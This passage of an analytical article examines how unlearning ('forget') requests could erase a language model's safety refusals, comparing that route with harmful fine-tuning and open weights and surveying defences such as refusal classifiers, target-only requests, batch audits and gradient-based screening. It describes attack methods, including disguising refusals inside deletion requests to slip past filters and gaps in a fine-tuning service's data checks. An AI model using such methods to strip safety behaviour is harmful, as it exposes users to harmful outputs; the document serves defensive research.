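Even for real personal data, the right has limits. The requester needs one of six grounds, such as that the data is no longer necessary, that the company processed it unlawfully, or that the person has withdrawn consent and the company has no other legal basis. Exceptions include freedom of expression, legal obligations, legal claims and some research. Article 12 normally gives the company a month to respond, which it can extend by two more for complex requests. The company may ask for proof of identity if it has reasonable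 doubts, and it may refuse requests that are manifestly unfounded or excessive, especially repetitive ones, but it must justify the refusal. A provider therefore has some time to examine a request and some grounds for refusing a long series of them.

The classifiers in Song and colleagues' experiments accepted any text that contained personal data, no matter whose. The law is narrower because it lets people request the erasure of their own details. The provider can remove a name and address without making the model forget a refusal in the same text. A forget set with details of hundreds of people isn't one person's request. The personal data in these experiments was synthetic, so no real person could have requested its erasure.

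If a provider trains on its users' chats, a conversation in which the model refused a user's request can be personal data about that user, including the refusal, and the user may be entitled to have it erased. But that right covers only the record and doesn't extend to how the model treats everyone else. True deletion would remove one conversation from the training data and leave the model refusing as before.

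The other two kinds of request that the classifiers accepted don't give anyone a better claim to have refusals erased. A copyright owner can object to the use of a novel, but a one-line stock refusal is probably too short and ordinary to be copyrighted. No one owns false news stories as a category. Article 16 lets people correct inaccurate data about themselves, but it doesn't let anyone decide which false statements a model should unlearn.

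In December 2024, the European Data Protection Board, which coordinates the national data protection authorities, issued an opinion that a model trained on personal data is not automatically anonymous. Authorities have to judge case by case whether the chance of extracting someone's data from the model is insignificant. If a company developed a model with unlawfully processed data, they can go as far as ordering it to erase the model. The opinion gives people stronger grounds to complain about their own data in a model, but it does not entitle them to have the model's refusals removed.

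Annotators, the people who write refusal demonstrations or choose between responses, have a better case than users who only receive refusals. In *Nowak*, a 2017 case about an accountancy exam, the EU's Court of Justice found that an examiner's comments relate to the examiner as well as to the candidate. By analogy, an annotator's answers may be personal data if the provider can link them to that person. Article 17 no longer applies once nobody can make that link. Otherwise, whether the annotator can have the answers erased depends on the provider's legal basis for processing them. If the provider relied only on consent, withdrawing it may be enough. For paid work, the provider often relies on a contract or its legitimate interests, which makes a request harder to win.

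When an annotator has a valid claim, the provider can remove that person's examples from the dataset before the next training run. With thousands of similar examples remaining, the model should still refuse. Running gradient ascent on the withdrawn refusals would be a poor substitute, since it could also suppress the behavior the model learned from everyone else's examples.

Withdrawing a whole dataset, perhaps after a licensing dispute, would be more serious. A provider that relied on one public collection could lose most of its safety examples, and a model retrained on the remaining data might refuse far less often. In that case, even exact unlearning would remove safety behavior, and the provider would need replacement examples before retraining.

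## Is an unlearning service a cheaper route than harmful fine-tuning?

Harmful fine-tuning was already so cheap in 2023 that a forget request could hardly cost less. A request might still be easier if a provider blocks harmful training data but accepts refusals, and Song and colleagues found such a gap in OpenAI's fine-tuning service. But a forget request could exploit this gap only if the provider changes its shared model when users ask, and it isn't clear that any provider does.

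### Ten examples for less than 20 cents

A customer of a fine-tuning service uploads examples, and the provider trains a copy of its model on them. The customer can use the copy but never sees its weights. In *Fine-Tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023), Qi and colleagues undid the safety training of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo this way, with ten examples and for less than $0.20. The fine-tuned model complied with a wide range of harmful requests, including requests for malware and hate speech.

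They also found that fine-tuning on harmless, widely used datasets weakened safety to some extent, so a customer could do this by accident. A policy brief summarising the work, from Stanford's institute for human-centered AI (Stanford HAI, 2024), argues that fine-tuning services bring the risks of closed models closer to those of open ones, even though customers have no direct access to the weights.

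Other researchers soon extended the attack. In 2024, Yi and colleagues reversed the labels in preference data so that training favoured the harmful answer in each pair. The same year, Halawi and colleagues showed that a customer could disguise harmful training data to get it past a provider's filters.

Providers responded with checks before and after training. By 2025, Microsoft was scanning uploaded data, stopping the job if it found harmful content above a set severity, and testing the finished model before the customer could deploy it. *Detecting adversarial fine-tuning* (2025) lists the existing defences as data filters, tests of the finished model and moderation during use. It explains that these can fail because a dataset can look innocent and the resulting model can behave well in every test until someone uses a trigger known only to the attacker. Fine-tuning on benign-looking data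 can also weaken refusals, as Guo and colleagues found in 13 open models and three commercial ones.

By 2025, the crude version of the attack had become harder on a well-guarded service, but the attack was still possible for people with more skill.

### GPT-4o forgets its refusals

Song and colleagues wanted to test refusal forgetting on a commercial model. They had no unlearning service to test, so they imitated one with OpenAI's fine-tuning service. The service offered DPO, so they used GPT-4o's own refusals as the rejected texts, and they also approximated NPO.

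The original GPT-4o had a harmfulness score of 7.7 on HEx-PHI. After refusal forgetting, the highest scores were 17.0 with DPO and 16.7 with the approximation of NPO. In a set of 300 requests, unsafe responses would rise from 23 to 51 with DPO and to 50 with the NPO approximation.

For comparison, they submitted four ordinary fine-tuning jobs to the same service:

| Training data | What happened |
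|---|---|
| Harmful requests with harmful answers | Rejected at data validation |
| Examples that give the model a new identity, with no openly harmful answers | Rejected at data validation |
| Preference pairs with the labels reversed | Rejected at data validation |
| Ordinary instructions and answers | Accepted, with little effect on the score |
| GPT-4o's refusals, as texts to forget | Accepted, and the score rose to as much as 17.0 |

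Refusal forgetting, which Song and colleagues call superior to the other methods, was superior at getting accepted. The three harmful jobs never ran, so nobody knows what they would have scored, and they might well have scored higher than 17.0. The comparison also leaves out subtler kinds of fine-tuning that other researchers had already shown to work.

The data check rejected the identity examples, which contain no openly harmful answers, so it must screen for more than harmful text. The reversed preference pairs and the refusal-forgetting data were both meant to make safe replies less likely, but the check stopped only the reversed pairs, in which the preferred text was a harmful answer. It seems to have detected well-known attacks but missed the general pattern of training a model against its own refusals. Even undisguised refusals got through, although a classifier that Song and colleagues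 trained for the purpose would have caught them.

The experiments on small models had no run without refusals in the forget set, a gap that the job with ordinary data partly fills. Its result suggests that further training on this service does little damage by itself. The job is an imperfect control because it used supervised fine-tuning rather than DPO. A better control would have used DPO with rejected texts that were harmless and unrelated to refusal.

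With 300 requests, sampling error is about 4 points either way for a score of 17, so a rise of more than 9 points is unlikely to be due to chance. But 17.0 is the highest result from several forget sets, and picking the highest tends to exaggerate an effect a little. Repeating the training might also give a different score. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025), a study of 150 fine-tuned versions of two models, found that fine-tuning makes safety scores lower and less consistent.

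### Three stages of checks

The same algorithm raised GPT-4o's score by 9.3 points, about a sixth of the 54-point rise for LLaMA and an eighth of the 72-point rise for Phi.

Song and colleagues attribute most of the difference to OpenAI's safeguards. They say OpenAI inspects the training data, then tests the finished model, then monitors its responses in use. Refusal forgetting passed the first two checks, so they suspect that the monitoring blocked many harmful responses.

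If they are right, the score of 17.0 measures what a user could get out of the service and is weaker evidence about the weights. The copy of GPT-4o may have lost many more of its refusals than the score reflects, because a filter hid the loss. Only OpenAI could have tested this, by running the same copy without the filter.

Their other explanation is that they couldn't tune GPT-4o as freely as the small models because OpenAI lets customers adjust only a few training settings.

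The second check may also have limited the result. OpenAI's developer guide *Direct preference optimization* says that OpenAI tests each fine-tuned model in 13 categories, including hate, instructions for self-harm and advice on illegal acts. If too many responses in a category fail, OpenAI blocks the model from deployment. The guide is more recent than the experiment, and the thresholds may have changed since. But if OpenAI used a similar test at the time, a copy that had lost most of its refusals could have failed it, and only a mildly damaged copy would have been available to test on HEx-PHI.

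GPT-4o's refusals were also unusually repetitive. Its 517 refusals used only 56 different wordings, while LLaMA's 509 used 345. Song and colleagues found that less varied forget sets did less damage when unlearning used task vectors. They didn't test this with DPO, but the repetition could be part of the reason GPT-4o changed so little. A larger model may also be harder to change with the same number of examples.

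### One customer's copy or everybody's model

In this experiment, OpenAI received training data from a paying customer, not a forget request, and trained a copy of GPT-4o for that customer without changing the model for anyone else. The result therefore shows a gap in how OpenAI moderated training data, not a breach of a public unlearning service. Song and colleagues reported the gap to OpenAI and kept the altered models within their research.

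A fine-tuned copy normally serves one customer and that customer's users. If the customer made it harmful on purpose, the main danger is what the customer does with it. If a provider applied the same update to a shared model, it would affect everyone who uses that model, including children, people in a crisis and companies whose products rely on the model refusing harmful requests.

For somebody who just wants harmful answers, the one attraction of changing a shared model is that their misuse would be harder to trace. A fine-tuned copy and its training examples belong to an account, which makes misuse fairly easy to trace. After a change to a shared model, the person could send harmful requests from any account, and those requests would be mixed in with everyone else's.

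That protection is limited, because providers monitor ordinary accounts too. OpenAI's *Safety checks* describes classifiers that sort requests to GPT-5 and later models by risk. If an organisation keeps sending high-risk requests, OpenAI warns it and can cut off its access. These checks focus on dangerous biology and chemistry, so they would catch only some of the requests that a damaged model might answer.

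Damage to a shared model is also harder to hide. Thousands of people might notice within hours that the model had begun to answer requests it used to decline, and the provider could restore the previous weights. A private copy can stay harmful for months without anyone outside the account noticing. A harmful change to a shared model would therefore harm more people, but probably for less time.

### Who still offers fine-tuning in late 2026?

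OpenAI is closing the service that both of these experiments relied on. On May 7, 2026, according to its *Deprecations* page, it stopped accepting organisations that had never fine-tuned a model. On July 2 it also shut out those that hadn't used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days. The remaining customers can start new jobs until January 6, 2027, and existing fine-tuned models will keep running until OpenAI retires their base models. OpenAI shut down GPT-3.5 Turbo, the target of the 20-cent attack, on October 23, 2026.

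Other companies continue to offer fine-tuning, with different limits:

- Microsoft lets existing customers train versions of GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 until at least April 2027.
- Google made supervised fine-tuning of Gemini 3.8 Flash generally available on November 20, 2026, according to *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes* (2026). Its cloud platform has also offered preference tuning of Gemini models, as *Tune Gemini models by using preference tuning* explains.
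- Amazon's cloud business, AWS, listed several of Amazon's own Nova models for fine-tuning in July 2026, along with Claude 3 Haiku, an older model from Anthropic.

AWS also fine-tunes open-weight models for its customers. In March 2026 it added the 12 listed in *Amazon SageMaker AI now supports serverless reinforcement fine-tuning for 12 additional models* (2026). They range from a 1.5-billion-parameter model to OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, and customers can train them with supervised fine-tuning, DPO or reinforcement learning. One of them is Llama 3.2 3B Instruct, the model that lost its refusals in Song and colleagues' main experiments.

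These fine-tuning services mostly cover smaller or older models. Google's release notes for the Gemini 4 models that came out in November 2026 don't mention tuning. Someone who wants to weaken the refusals of the most capable closed models may therefore have no fine-tuning service to use.

Song and colleagues tried refusal forgetting only on OpenAI's service, so it is also unclear how the other services would respond. Google's preference tuning takes the same general kind of data, but its checks may be better or worse than OpenAI's at detecting what the data is for.

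### Does any provider change a shared model on request?

None of the public evidence reviewed here shows a provider changing a shared model's weights because a user asked. The two providers in Song and colleagues' study are hypothetical. Some company may do this privately, particularly for a model that only its own staff use, but the case for a threat to public chatbots still rests on the assumption that their providers would change the weights at users' request.

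A provider has good reasons to avoid unlearning, since any change to the weights can affect unrelated behavior and the provider would have to test the whole model again before redeploying it. Two simpler options are to filter the model's outputs, for example to keep a particular address from reaching users, and to leave the data out of the next model's training.

Waiting for the next model can take a while, though perhaps less time than expected. The first GPT-5 model dates from August 7, 2025, and OpenAI scheduled its removal for December 11, 2026, about 16 months later. That is much longer than the GDPR's usual one-month deadline, so a provider might use a filter right away and drop the data from the next training run.

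Neither retraining without the named data nor filtering outputs removes refusals the way approximate unlearning does. If a request names the model's own replies, those replies may not be in the training data, so there may be nothing to leave out. If a filter blocked the sentence "I can't assist with that", the model would still have refused, and the user would see an error or an empty reply rather than a harmful answer.

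There is one exception. Some systems might respond to a blocked reply by having the model try again until a reply gets through. If the system threw away every refusal in the toy model, which starts with 4% compliance and 1% gibberish, the probability of compliance would become

0.04 / (0.04 + 0.01) = 80%

without any change to the weights. A provider that filters outputs and retries should therefore make sure that nobody can add a refusal to the list of blocked texts.

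### Open weights make both services unnecessary

When a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone with the right hardware can download and train it. They don't need to send a provider an unlearning request, and no one checks their data, tests the result or watches how they use it. They can train the model to make refusals less likely or harmful answers more likely, or remove the refusal direction that Arditi and colleagues found. They also choose the learning rate and can start over as often as they like.

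Small models don't need much hardware. Song and colleagues ran their unlearning experiments on four Nvidia A100 GPUs. Larger models need more expensive hardware, which people can rent.

Both of the small models in those experiments have public weights. An attacker with a copy of such a model would gain nothing by sending a forget request to a company that hosts it, unless the aim was to change what the company's other users see. The experiments are still useful as a simulation of what might happen inside a closed service.

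A forget request would matter most for a closed model with a harmful capability that no open model has. How many such models exist, and how long they remain in that position, depends on how far open models lag behind closed ones.

### When would a forget request be cheaper?

The table compares the three routes. The entries for forget requests assume a provider that runs approximate unlearning on a shared model.

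| | Forget request | Fine-tuning service | Open weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Anyone who may file a request | Customers of certain companies | Anyone with the hardware |
| Examples | 50 refusals had a large effect on small models | 10 were enough in 2023 | No limit |
| Harmful text needed? | No | Usually, but not always | No |
| Chance of rejection | Unknown | High for well-known attacks on OpenAI's service | None |
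| Control over training | None | A few settings | Complete |
| Waiting time | Possibly weeks | Minutes to hours, plus checks | Depends on hardware |
| Who gets the changed model | Everyone on the service | One customer | Whoever has the copy |

OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning* is the source for the fine-tuning waiting time. It also sets a minimum of ten examples per job, the same number the 2023 attack used.

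Fine-tuning a model toward harmful answers takes fewer examples than unlearning its refusals, as the toy model suggested. But refusals are easier to get. An attacker can collect them by sending a model harmful requests, but needs another source for harmful answers, and possessing or uploading those may itself break a service's rules.

Neither route clearly has the larger effect. Mushtaq and colleagues ran both on the same models and found refusal forgetting about as effective as fine-tuning on harmful answers. But a forget request can't teach a model anything new, so it is the weaker method if the person needs knowledge the model lacks.

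The fee is so small that it hardly matters. What counts is the effort behind each attempt and the chance that it gets through. Let c be the cost of one attempt, including the time to prepare it and the risk of losing an account, and let p be the chance of success. If attempts are independent, the expected cost of succeeding once is

c / p

Suppose, using invented numbers, that one in 20 fine-tuning jobs and one in two forget requests get past the checks. The forget request then takes less effort overall as long as each attempt takes less than ten times the effort of a fine-tuning attempt. If no provider changes shared weights on request, the chance of success, p, is zero and no amount of effort is enough. With open weights, p is close to 1. Real attempts aren't independent, since a provider that catches someone once will probably look harder the next time, so a low p means more effort than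 this calculation implies.

A forget request would therefore be the cheaper route only under fairly demanding conditions. The provider must change the model's weights, accept texts from users without checking whether they are refusals or where they came from, and redeploy the model without testing whether it still refuses. Fine-tuning must also be unavailable or well guarded, and no open model can be good enough for the attacker's purpose.

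A company's private model could meet most of these conditions. An employee may have no right to train the model but be able to file deletion requests, which the company may accept without inspection because it trusts its staff. That trust would make an attack easy for a disgruntled employee. If the model runs without outside filters, a successful request could do more damage than the GPT-4o test did.

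Fine-tuning a copy or downloading a model doesn't affect a service's other customers, so somebody who wants to harm the service itself has to change the shared model. For that person, a forget request could be worthwhile even if it cost far more than fine-tuning.

OpenAI's withdrawal from fine-tuning makes forget requests relatively more attractive by removing one alternative. But this matters only if providers start to unlearn on request. A company that replaced its fine-tuning service with an unlearning service would again let users influence the weights, this time of the model everyone uses, and it would need checks at least as strict as those it had for fine-tuning.

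## How can a provider screen forget requests before acting on them?

The filters that Song and colleagues tested detect only private, false or copyrighted text, so a provider also has to check for material that the model should keep. The best-tested method is a classifier that recognises refusals, which caught 92.7% of the bad texts on average. Nobody has published how often it would flag an honest request.

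### Accurate filters with the wrong target

All three filters classified at least 99.3% of ordinary test data correctly, and they should stop a plain refusal, which contains nothing private, false or copyrighted. But when Song and colleagues disguised refusals as ordinary deletion requests, more than 96% of the texts passed. At least 93.3% still passed when language models or fixed rules replaced the filters. Better accuracy couldn't have solved the problem, because the disguised texts did contain the kind of content the filters were built to detect.

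The disguised refusals still did damage, and how much depended on the algorithm. With DPO, they did less damage than plain refusals. LLaMA scored 53.0 to 60.7 for harmfulness on HEx-PHI, compared with 61.3 for plain refusals, and Phi scored 15.0 to 59.7, compared with 77.3. With task-vector subtraction, they did more damage to LLaMA, which scored 35.3 to 58.0, compared with 32.0 for plain refusals.

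A list of forbidden sentences wouldn't be enough either, because unlearning seems to depend more on a text's meaning than on its wording. In *LLM Unlearning on Noisy Forget Sets*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had a model forget hazardous knowledge using reworded, watermarked or partly masked texts. Forgetting worked about as well as with the original texts, with up to 30% of the tokens masked. They didn't test refusals, but unlearning a reworded refusal would probably still do damage.

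The same finding could help providers. If an honest request still works with part of the text missing, the provider can cut out any refusal and unlearn only the private details, instead of accepting or rejecting the whole text.

### A classifier that recognises refusals

Song and colleagues trained BERT, a small language model, to tell refusals from other text. They used 4,811 of the target model's own safe responses to harmful requests as the refusals and 4,811 Wikipedia summaries as the other text.

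They then trained a second version on twice as much data, adding disguised refusals that contained false claims about COVID-19 and the same claims without refusals. Because both kinds of examples contained the false claims, the classifier couldn't flag text just for containing misinformation.

The table shows recall, the percentage of bad texts that each version caught, for refusals from LLaMA.

| Test set | First version | Enriched version |
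|---|---|---|
| Plain refusals | 100 | 100 |
| Disguised with private details | 99.0 | 99.4 |
| Disguised with more varied private details | 87.2 | 90.4 |
| Disguised with fake news | 71.5 | 84.7 |
| Disguised with copyrighted text | 70.1 | 89.2 |
| Average | 85.6 | 92.7 |

The 92.7% average includes the plain refusals, which are the easy case. Without them, it is 90.9%. The refusals and surrounding material in the test sets came from different sources than those in the training data, so the classifier handles new subjects. But the same procedure produced the disguised texts in both, so the results are weaker evidence of how it would handle a different kind of disguise.

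The enriched classifier did better on requests aimed at GPT-4o, with recall between 97.7% and 100% on the four test sets. In two of the sets, too few texts got past the classifier to meet OpenAI's minimum of ten for a training job. In each of the other two, roughly a dozen got past it, and the model's harmfulness score was 8.7 after training on them, compared with 7.7 originally. Those scores correspond to 26 and 23 unsafe responses out of 300, a difference that could easily be chance.

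Song and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o's refusals are easier to detect because they are so repetitive. They are also shorter, averaging 16.5 words against 29.8 for LLaMA's. A classifier trained on the same few wordings can recognize them more easily, including inside a longer text. A lookup list of GPT-4o's 56 wordings would catch every plain refusal in that set. Models whose refusals are longer and more varied would probably be harder to protect this way.

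### What 89% recall lets through

The set with copyrighted text shows why high recall may not be enough. If a user submits 509 disguised refusals and the classifier catches 89.2% of them, the number that gets through is

509 × (1 − 0.892) ≈ 55

At the 84.7% recall for fake news, about 78 requests would get through screening. In the earlier experiments, forget sets of 50 were enough to raise harmfulness scores about fivefold on average.

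The comparison is rough because the texts that escape detection may be the ones that keep the least of the refusal, and those may do less damage. Song and colleagues trained on the leftover texts only for GPT-4o, so the effect of training on LLaMA's 55 is unknown.

When a classifier flags 454 of a user's 509 texts, the provider should hold the whole request. The 55 unflagged texts matter only if the provider discards the flagged ones and carries out the rest of the request, and there is no good reason to do that.

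### Why most alarms would be false

Song and colleagues report recall but no false-alarm rate. Recall alone means little, since a classifier that flagged every text would score 100%. Their only examples of harmless text were encyclopedia summaries and false claims about COVID-19, which rarely contain anything like a refusal. Real requests might include customer-service letters, dialogue from novels or a user's own chat logs, all of which can contain a polite "I can't help with that".

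False alarms matter because malicious requests are probably rare. Let q be the share of requests that are malicious, r the recall and f the false-alarm rate. The share of flagged requests that are malicious is then

rq / [rq + f(1 − q)]

Even a good classifier can flag far more honest requests than malicious ones when malicious requests are rare. Suppose, hypothetically, that one request in a thousand is malicious, and that a classifier catches 90% of malicious requests and wrongly flags 1% of honest ones. Out of 100,000 requests, it would flag 90 of the 100 malicious ones and 999 of the 99,900 honest ones. Only about 8% of the 1,089 flagged requests would be malicious. To raise that share to half, the provider would need to cut the false-alarm rate to about 0.09%.

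The classifier would still be useful, because staff would have to read 1,089 requests instead of 100,000. But if the provider rejected flagged requests automatically, it would turn away 999 honest people, some of whom have a legal right to deletion.

Counting the flagged texts in each request can help a lot. Suppose each request contains ten texts, the same 90% detection rate and 1% false-positive rate apply to each text, and the provider holds a request only if at least three texts are flagged. If errors are independent, the provider would hold about 0.011% of honest requests and almost every request made up of refusals. About 90% of the held requests would then be malicious, up from 8%.

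Real errors aren't independent. Someone who submits ten chat logs may have a polite refusal in every one and trigger ten false alarms. The rule would also miss a request with only one or two refusals, so the provider would have to keep a running count of refusals across requests.

### Letting the user name only the target

A provider can avoid much of this by not accepting texts at all. In *From Anchors to Supervision*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) propose that the user give only a name, or a short description if the name is ambiguous. The provider then builds the forget set from what its own model recalls about that person. Their system, MAGE, works in four steps:

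1. It asks the model about the person ten times and extracts the names and events from each reply.
2. It keeps the items that recur in at least 20% or 30% of the replies, depending on the test, and treats those as memorised.
3. It asks about each of these items in connection with the person, which produces a map of linked facts.
4. It follows the stronger links more often, and has the model write questions whose answer is the person's name.

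For Taylor Swift, MAGE generates questions such as which artist released "Blank Space" in 2014. A provider can use the questions it generates about related people, such as Ed Sheeran, as a retain set.

Li and colleagues used NPO to make Llama-2-7B-Chat forget eight famous people. The model's score on questions about them fell from 0.68 to 0.33 with MAGE, and to 0.37 with a forget set that GPT-4o wrote from Wikipedia pages. So the provider doesn't seem to need texts from the user or any other outside source. But with MAGE, the score on related people also fell, from 0.69 to 0.40, and general factual recall fell by more than half. The Wikipedia-based set caused similar losses.

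MAGE needs a moderate number of queries. It took about 88 rounds of up to ten queries each for a famous person, and about 14 rounds for an invented author about whom the model knew little. It can also miss details. For one invented author, it recovered the birthplace, awards and books but not the gender or the parents' jobs. A person who wants a specific detail removed may therefore still have to specify it.

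Under this arrangement, a user can't put refusals or a stranger's personal data into the forget set. Honest users don't have to upload their private details again. *Confess What You Know* traced accidental damage to forget sets that don't match the model's knowledge, and a set based on what the model recalls should avoid some of that damage.

The most obvious remaining problem is that someone could name a safety behavior instead of a person. Other systems already accept broader targets. *Concept Unlearning in Large Language Models via Self-Constructed Knowledge Triplets* (2025) has the model write out what it knows about a concept and then forget it. In *LLM Unlearning Without an Expert Curated Dataset* (2025), a language model writes a textbook-style forget set for a whole domain. If the named concept were "harmlessness", a system like these might itself generate refusals as the material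 to forget. A provider can prevent this by letting the public name only people, works and specific records, and letting only its own staff name concepts.

Refusals could also get into the forget set by accident. A safety-trained model may decline to discuss a private person, and if a simple system used the model's replies as the forget set, the model would unlearn those refusals. MAGE should mostly avoid this because it extracts names and events, but Li and colleagues do not report a test of refusals. A provider should run its refusal classifier on the forget sets it builds as well as on those it receives.

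Even when a request names what the model should forget, the provider still has to check that the requester has the authority to make it. Naming the target also doesn't prevent a good-faith request from weakening refusals when the forget set and refusal behavior depend on the same weights. In *Revocable Learned State via Process Sidecars* (2026), for example, gradient ascent on a secret also destroyed refusal behavior.

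### Reviewing whole batches and accounts

A provider that does accept texts can learn more from a batch than from each text separately. One customer letter containing "I can't assist with that" is unremarkable, but 40 unrelated people asking a provider to delete the same sentence would be very strange. (A search of the safety-training data can add evidence, although stock refusals also match by coincidence.)

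The closest existing system for comparing requests is FIT, which Xu, Du and colleagues (2026) describe in *FIT to Forget*. It splits each new request into chunks and compares them with all earlier requests. If a chunk closely resembles an earlier one, FIT checks whether leaving it out changes the model's loss on the request, and drops the chunk if the change is small. This filtering is meant to stop overlapping requests from reducing the model's general ability. *FIT to Forget* tests the system on up to 300 requests in a row.

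FIT's threat model includes someone who floods the provider with requests to make the model collapse, but not someone who targets refusals. Comparing requests as FIT does should still help, because near-identical refusals would stand out even if they came from different accounts. FIT would only discard the repeats, so a provider worried about abuse should also record them and look at who sent them.

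Researchers have already tested reviewing a whole job at once for fine-tuning. In *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents*, Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025) gave an AI agent the training data and the models from before and after training. The agent could read examples, question both models and test responses to harmful requests before giving the job a risk score. They ran 20 audits on each of eight harmful jobs and five harmless ones. Basic content moderation caught none of the harmful jobs because no single example in them looked harmful.

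With all its tools, the agent caught 56.2% of the harmful jobs at a 1% false-alarm rate. Unlike the refusal classifier, this method has a published trade-off between detection and false alarms, but it is fragile. There were only 100 audits of harmless jobs, so a 1% rate means a single false alarm. When Egler and colleagues allowed none, detection fell to 6.2%. If one job in a thousand were harmful, the 1% setting would still produce about 18 false alarms for every harmful job caught.

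The agent has been tried only on fine-tuning jobs. It might catch forget sets full of refusals more easily, because a model that has lost its refusals answers plain harmful requests, while several of the attacks in the test stay hidden until someone uses a secret trigger or code. But the audit needs a model that has already been changed, so the provider would first have to run the unlearning on a private copy. The audit is therefore better suited to batches already flagged by checks that need less computation.

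### Predicting the effect on refusals

Instead of judging what a text looks like, a provider can estimate what forgetting it would do to the model. Hu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *GradShield*, do this for fine-tuning data. They first measure how inclined the model is to refuse a harmful request, using the logits of two possible first words of its reply:

S = z("I") − z("Sure")

A reply that starts with "I" is usually a refusal ("I can't…"), and one that starts with "Sure" usually isn't. For a training text t, one small fine-tuning step changes S by about

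+η ∇log p(t) · ∇S

If the result is strongly negative, the text makes refusal less likely, and GradShield removes it.

Gradient ascent reverses the update, so forgetting the same text changes S by about

−η ∇log p(t) · ∇S

Refusals are among the most dangerous texts to include in a forget set, even though they are among the safest to fine-tune on. A provider that reused its fine-tuning filter to screen forget requests, without reversing the filter's scores, would therefore approve the texts it should reject.

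Another difficulty is that a threshold chosen for fine-tuning data could miss a harmful forget request, because the request's gradient can be small at first. In the toy model from earlier, let S be the gap between the logits for refuse and comply. The first step of harmful fine-tuning lowers S by 1.91η, but the first step of gradient ascent on the refusal lowers it by only 0.09η, because the model already refuses with 95% probability. Five steps of gradient ascent are still enough to eliminate the refusal.

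Comparing only the directions of the two gradients fixes this in the toy model. The cosine similarity between the update and the direction that lowers S fastest is 0.98 for forgetting the refusal and 1.00 for harmful fine-tuning. In a real model, ignoring gradient size would also give more weight to texts with tiny, noisy gradients. Nobody seems to have tried this comparison on forget requests.

GradShield worked well at screening fine-tuning data. Hu and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on 1,000 ordinary examples and 100 harmful ones, after which 98% of harmful requests succeeded. Screening the data with GradShield cut that rate to 1%, compared with 75% for OpenAI's moderation tool and 7% for Llama Guard. When the bad examples gave the model a new identity and contained nothing openly harmful, the rate was again 1% with GradShield, but 53% with Llama Guard. Scoring the data with GradShield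 takes about as long as one pass of training.

GradShield sets its threshold from the distribution of scores in a dataset, which is harder when most of the data is harmful. When 90% of the examples were harmful, the attack success rate was still 95% after one round of filtering and fell to 25% after a second. A malicious forget request could consist almost entirely of refusals, so a provider should set the threshold using earlier honest requests rather than the request it is checking.

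In *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026), fine-tuning on 100 random harmless examples left one model complying with 83.0% of harmful requests. Choosing the 100 examples whose gradients conflicted least with safety reduced this to 54.2%, which is still a severe loss of safety. Fine-tuning can weaken refusals even when no example looks dangerous by this measure, and the same may be true of unlearning.

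Reddy, Abbas and colleagues (2026), in *Follow the Gradient*, show that this kind of scoring is fast enough for a large service. They scored 939,343 training examples in about an hour on eight high-end GPUs, partly by computing gradients only for the last four blocks of the network. Accuracy depended heavily on the model. When they used the scores to pick out the insecure code that had made two models broadly misaligned, the AUROC was 0.865 for a Mistral model but only 0.604 for a Qwen model (guessing would give 0.5). Gradients from one model also didn't always work for another, so a provider would have to test the method on its own model.

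Reddy and colleagues then removed the most suspicious 20% of a public training set, which cut the success rate of one attack by up to 22%. A provider needs a much more precise score than a developer who can discard a fifth of the training data, because the provider can't refuse a fifth of its lawful deletion requests.

These three studies tested only fine-tuning data. In *PreUnlearn*, Su, Shah and Le (2026) tested actual unlearning, but they measured damage to knowledge, not refusals. They used gradient ascent, NPO and a third algorithm to make two models forget 100 different sets of Wikipedia passages. They then trained simple statistical models to predict the damage to other passages from features of the texts, such as their length and similarity to the forget set, so making a prediction requires no gradients or trial run.

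The predictions ranked the damage well for gradient ascent, with a rank correlation as high as 0.93 (1 is a perfect ranking). For NPO, the best predictions reached at least 0.51 on each of the two models. These results may be optimistic, because the correlation for gradient ascent was only 0.54 in a follow-up experiment on Llama that apparently used the same procedure.

The most useful single feature was the distance between the forget set and the passages at risk, measured on numerical summaries of their meaning. A provider could instead measure the distance between each new forget request and its own refusals. This would take little enough computation to do for every request, but Su and colleagues warn that their measure of damage can miss changes in refusal behavior. The provider would have to measure refusals in unlearning runs and retrain the predictor on the results. NPO would be the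 hardest case because its damage was the least predictable of the three, and it was one of the two algorithms that weakened refusals most in the earlier experiments.

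## How can refusals be protected during and after unlearning?

Screening will miss some bad requests, and an honest request can weaken refusals by accident, so a provider also needs safeguards that don't depend on identifying harmful requests. The provider can train the model to keep refusing while forgetting something else, test the changed model before release, and repair or discard the model if it fails. In the closest experiment, keeping some refusals in the retain set reduced the damage to other subjects by 63% in one model and 38% in another.

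### Adding refusals to the retain set

After finding that forgetting safety refusals weakened refusals on most other subjects, Mushtaq and colleagues tried to contain the damage. They put refusals on the other subjects into the retain set, in equal shares, and trained on both sets at once. The combined loss is

w₁ × NPO loss on the forget set + w₂ × average of −log p(y | x) on the retain set

where w₁ and w₂ set how much each part counts. The second part is the ordinary loss of safety training, so it makes the retained refusals more likely. They also added ordinary instructions with helpful answers, so that the model wouldn't start refusing everything.

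The gradients from earlier show when this can work. Let g_A be the gradient of the log-probability of a forgotten refusal and g_B that of a retained one. One small step changes the log-probability of the retained refusal by about

η × (w₂ |g_B|² − w₁ W g_A · g_B)

and that of the forgotten refusal by about

η × (w₂ g_A · g_B − w₁ W |g_A|²)

Suppose the two gradients have equal length and a cosine similarity of c. The retained refusal does not weaken if w₂ / (w₁W) is at least c, and the other refusal is still forgotten if the ratio is below 1/c. With c = 0.5, any ratio between 0.5 and 2 achieves both, but with c = 0.9, the ratio must be between 0.9 and 1.11. It's therefore hard to forget one refusal while keeping a very similar one. A phone number probably has little in common with a refusal, so a provider should be able to forget the number and protect the refusal.

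The table shows refusal rates in percent after the models unlearned their safety refusals, with and without refusals in the retain set. As before, the bias and toxicity rows give the percentage of responses the judge did not find biased or toxic.

| Test | Mistral, original | Mistral, without | Mistral, with | Qwen, original | Qwen, without | Qwen, with |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety (to be forgotten) | 94.0 | 36.6 | 40.9 | 98.0 | 18.3 | 16.1 |
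| Cybersecurity | 67.0 | 10.0 | 69.5 | 93.0 | 13.0 | 55.0 |
| Bias | 96.5 | 39.5 | 56.5 | 100 | 62.0 | 70.0 |
| Toxicity | 100 | 96.5 | 94.0 | 100 | 71.0 | 83.0 |
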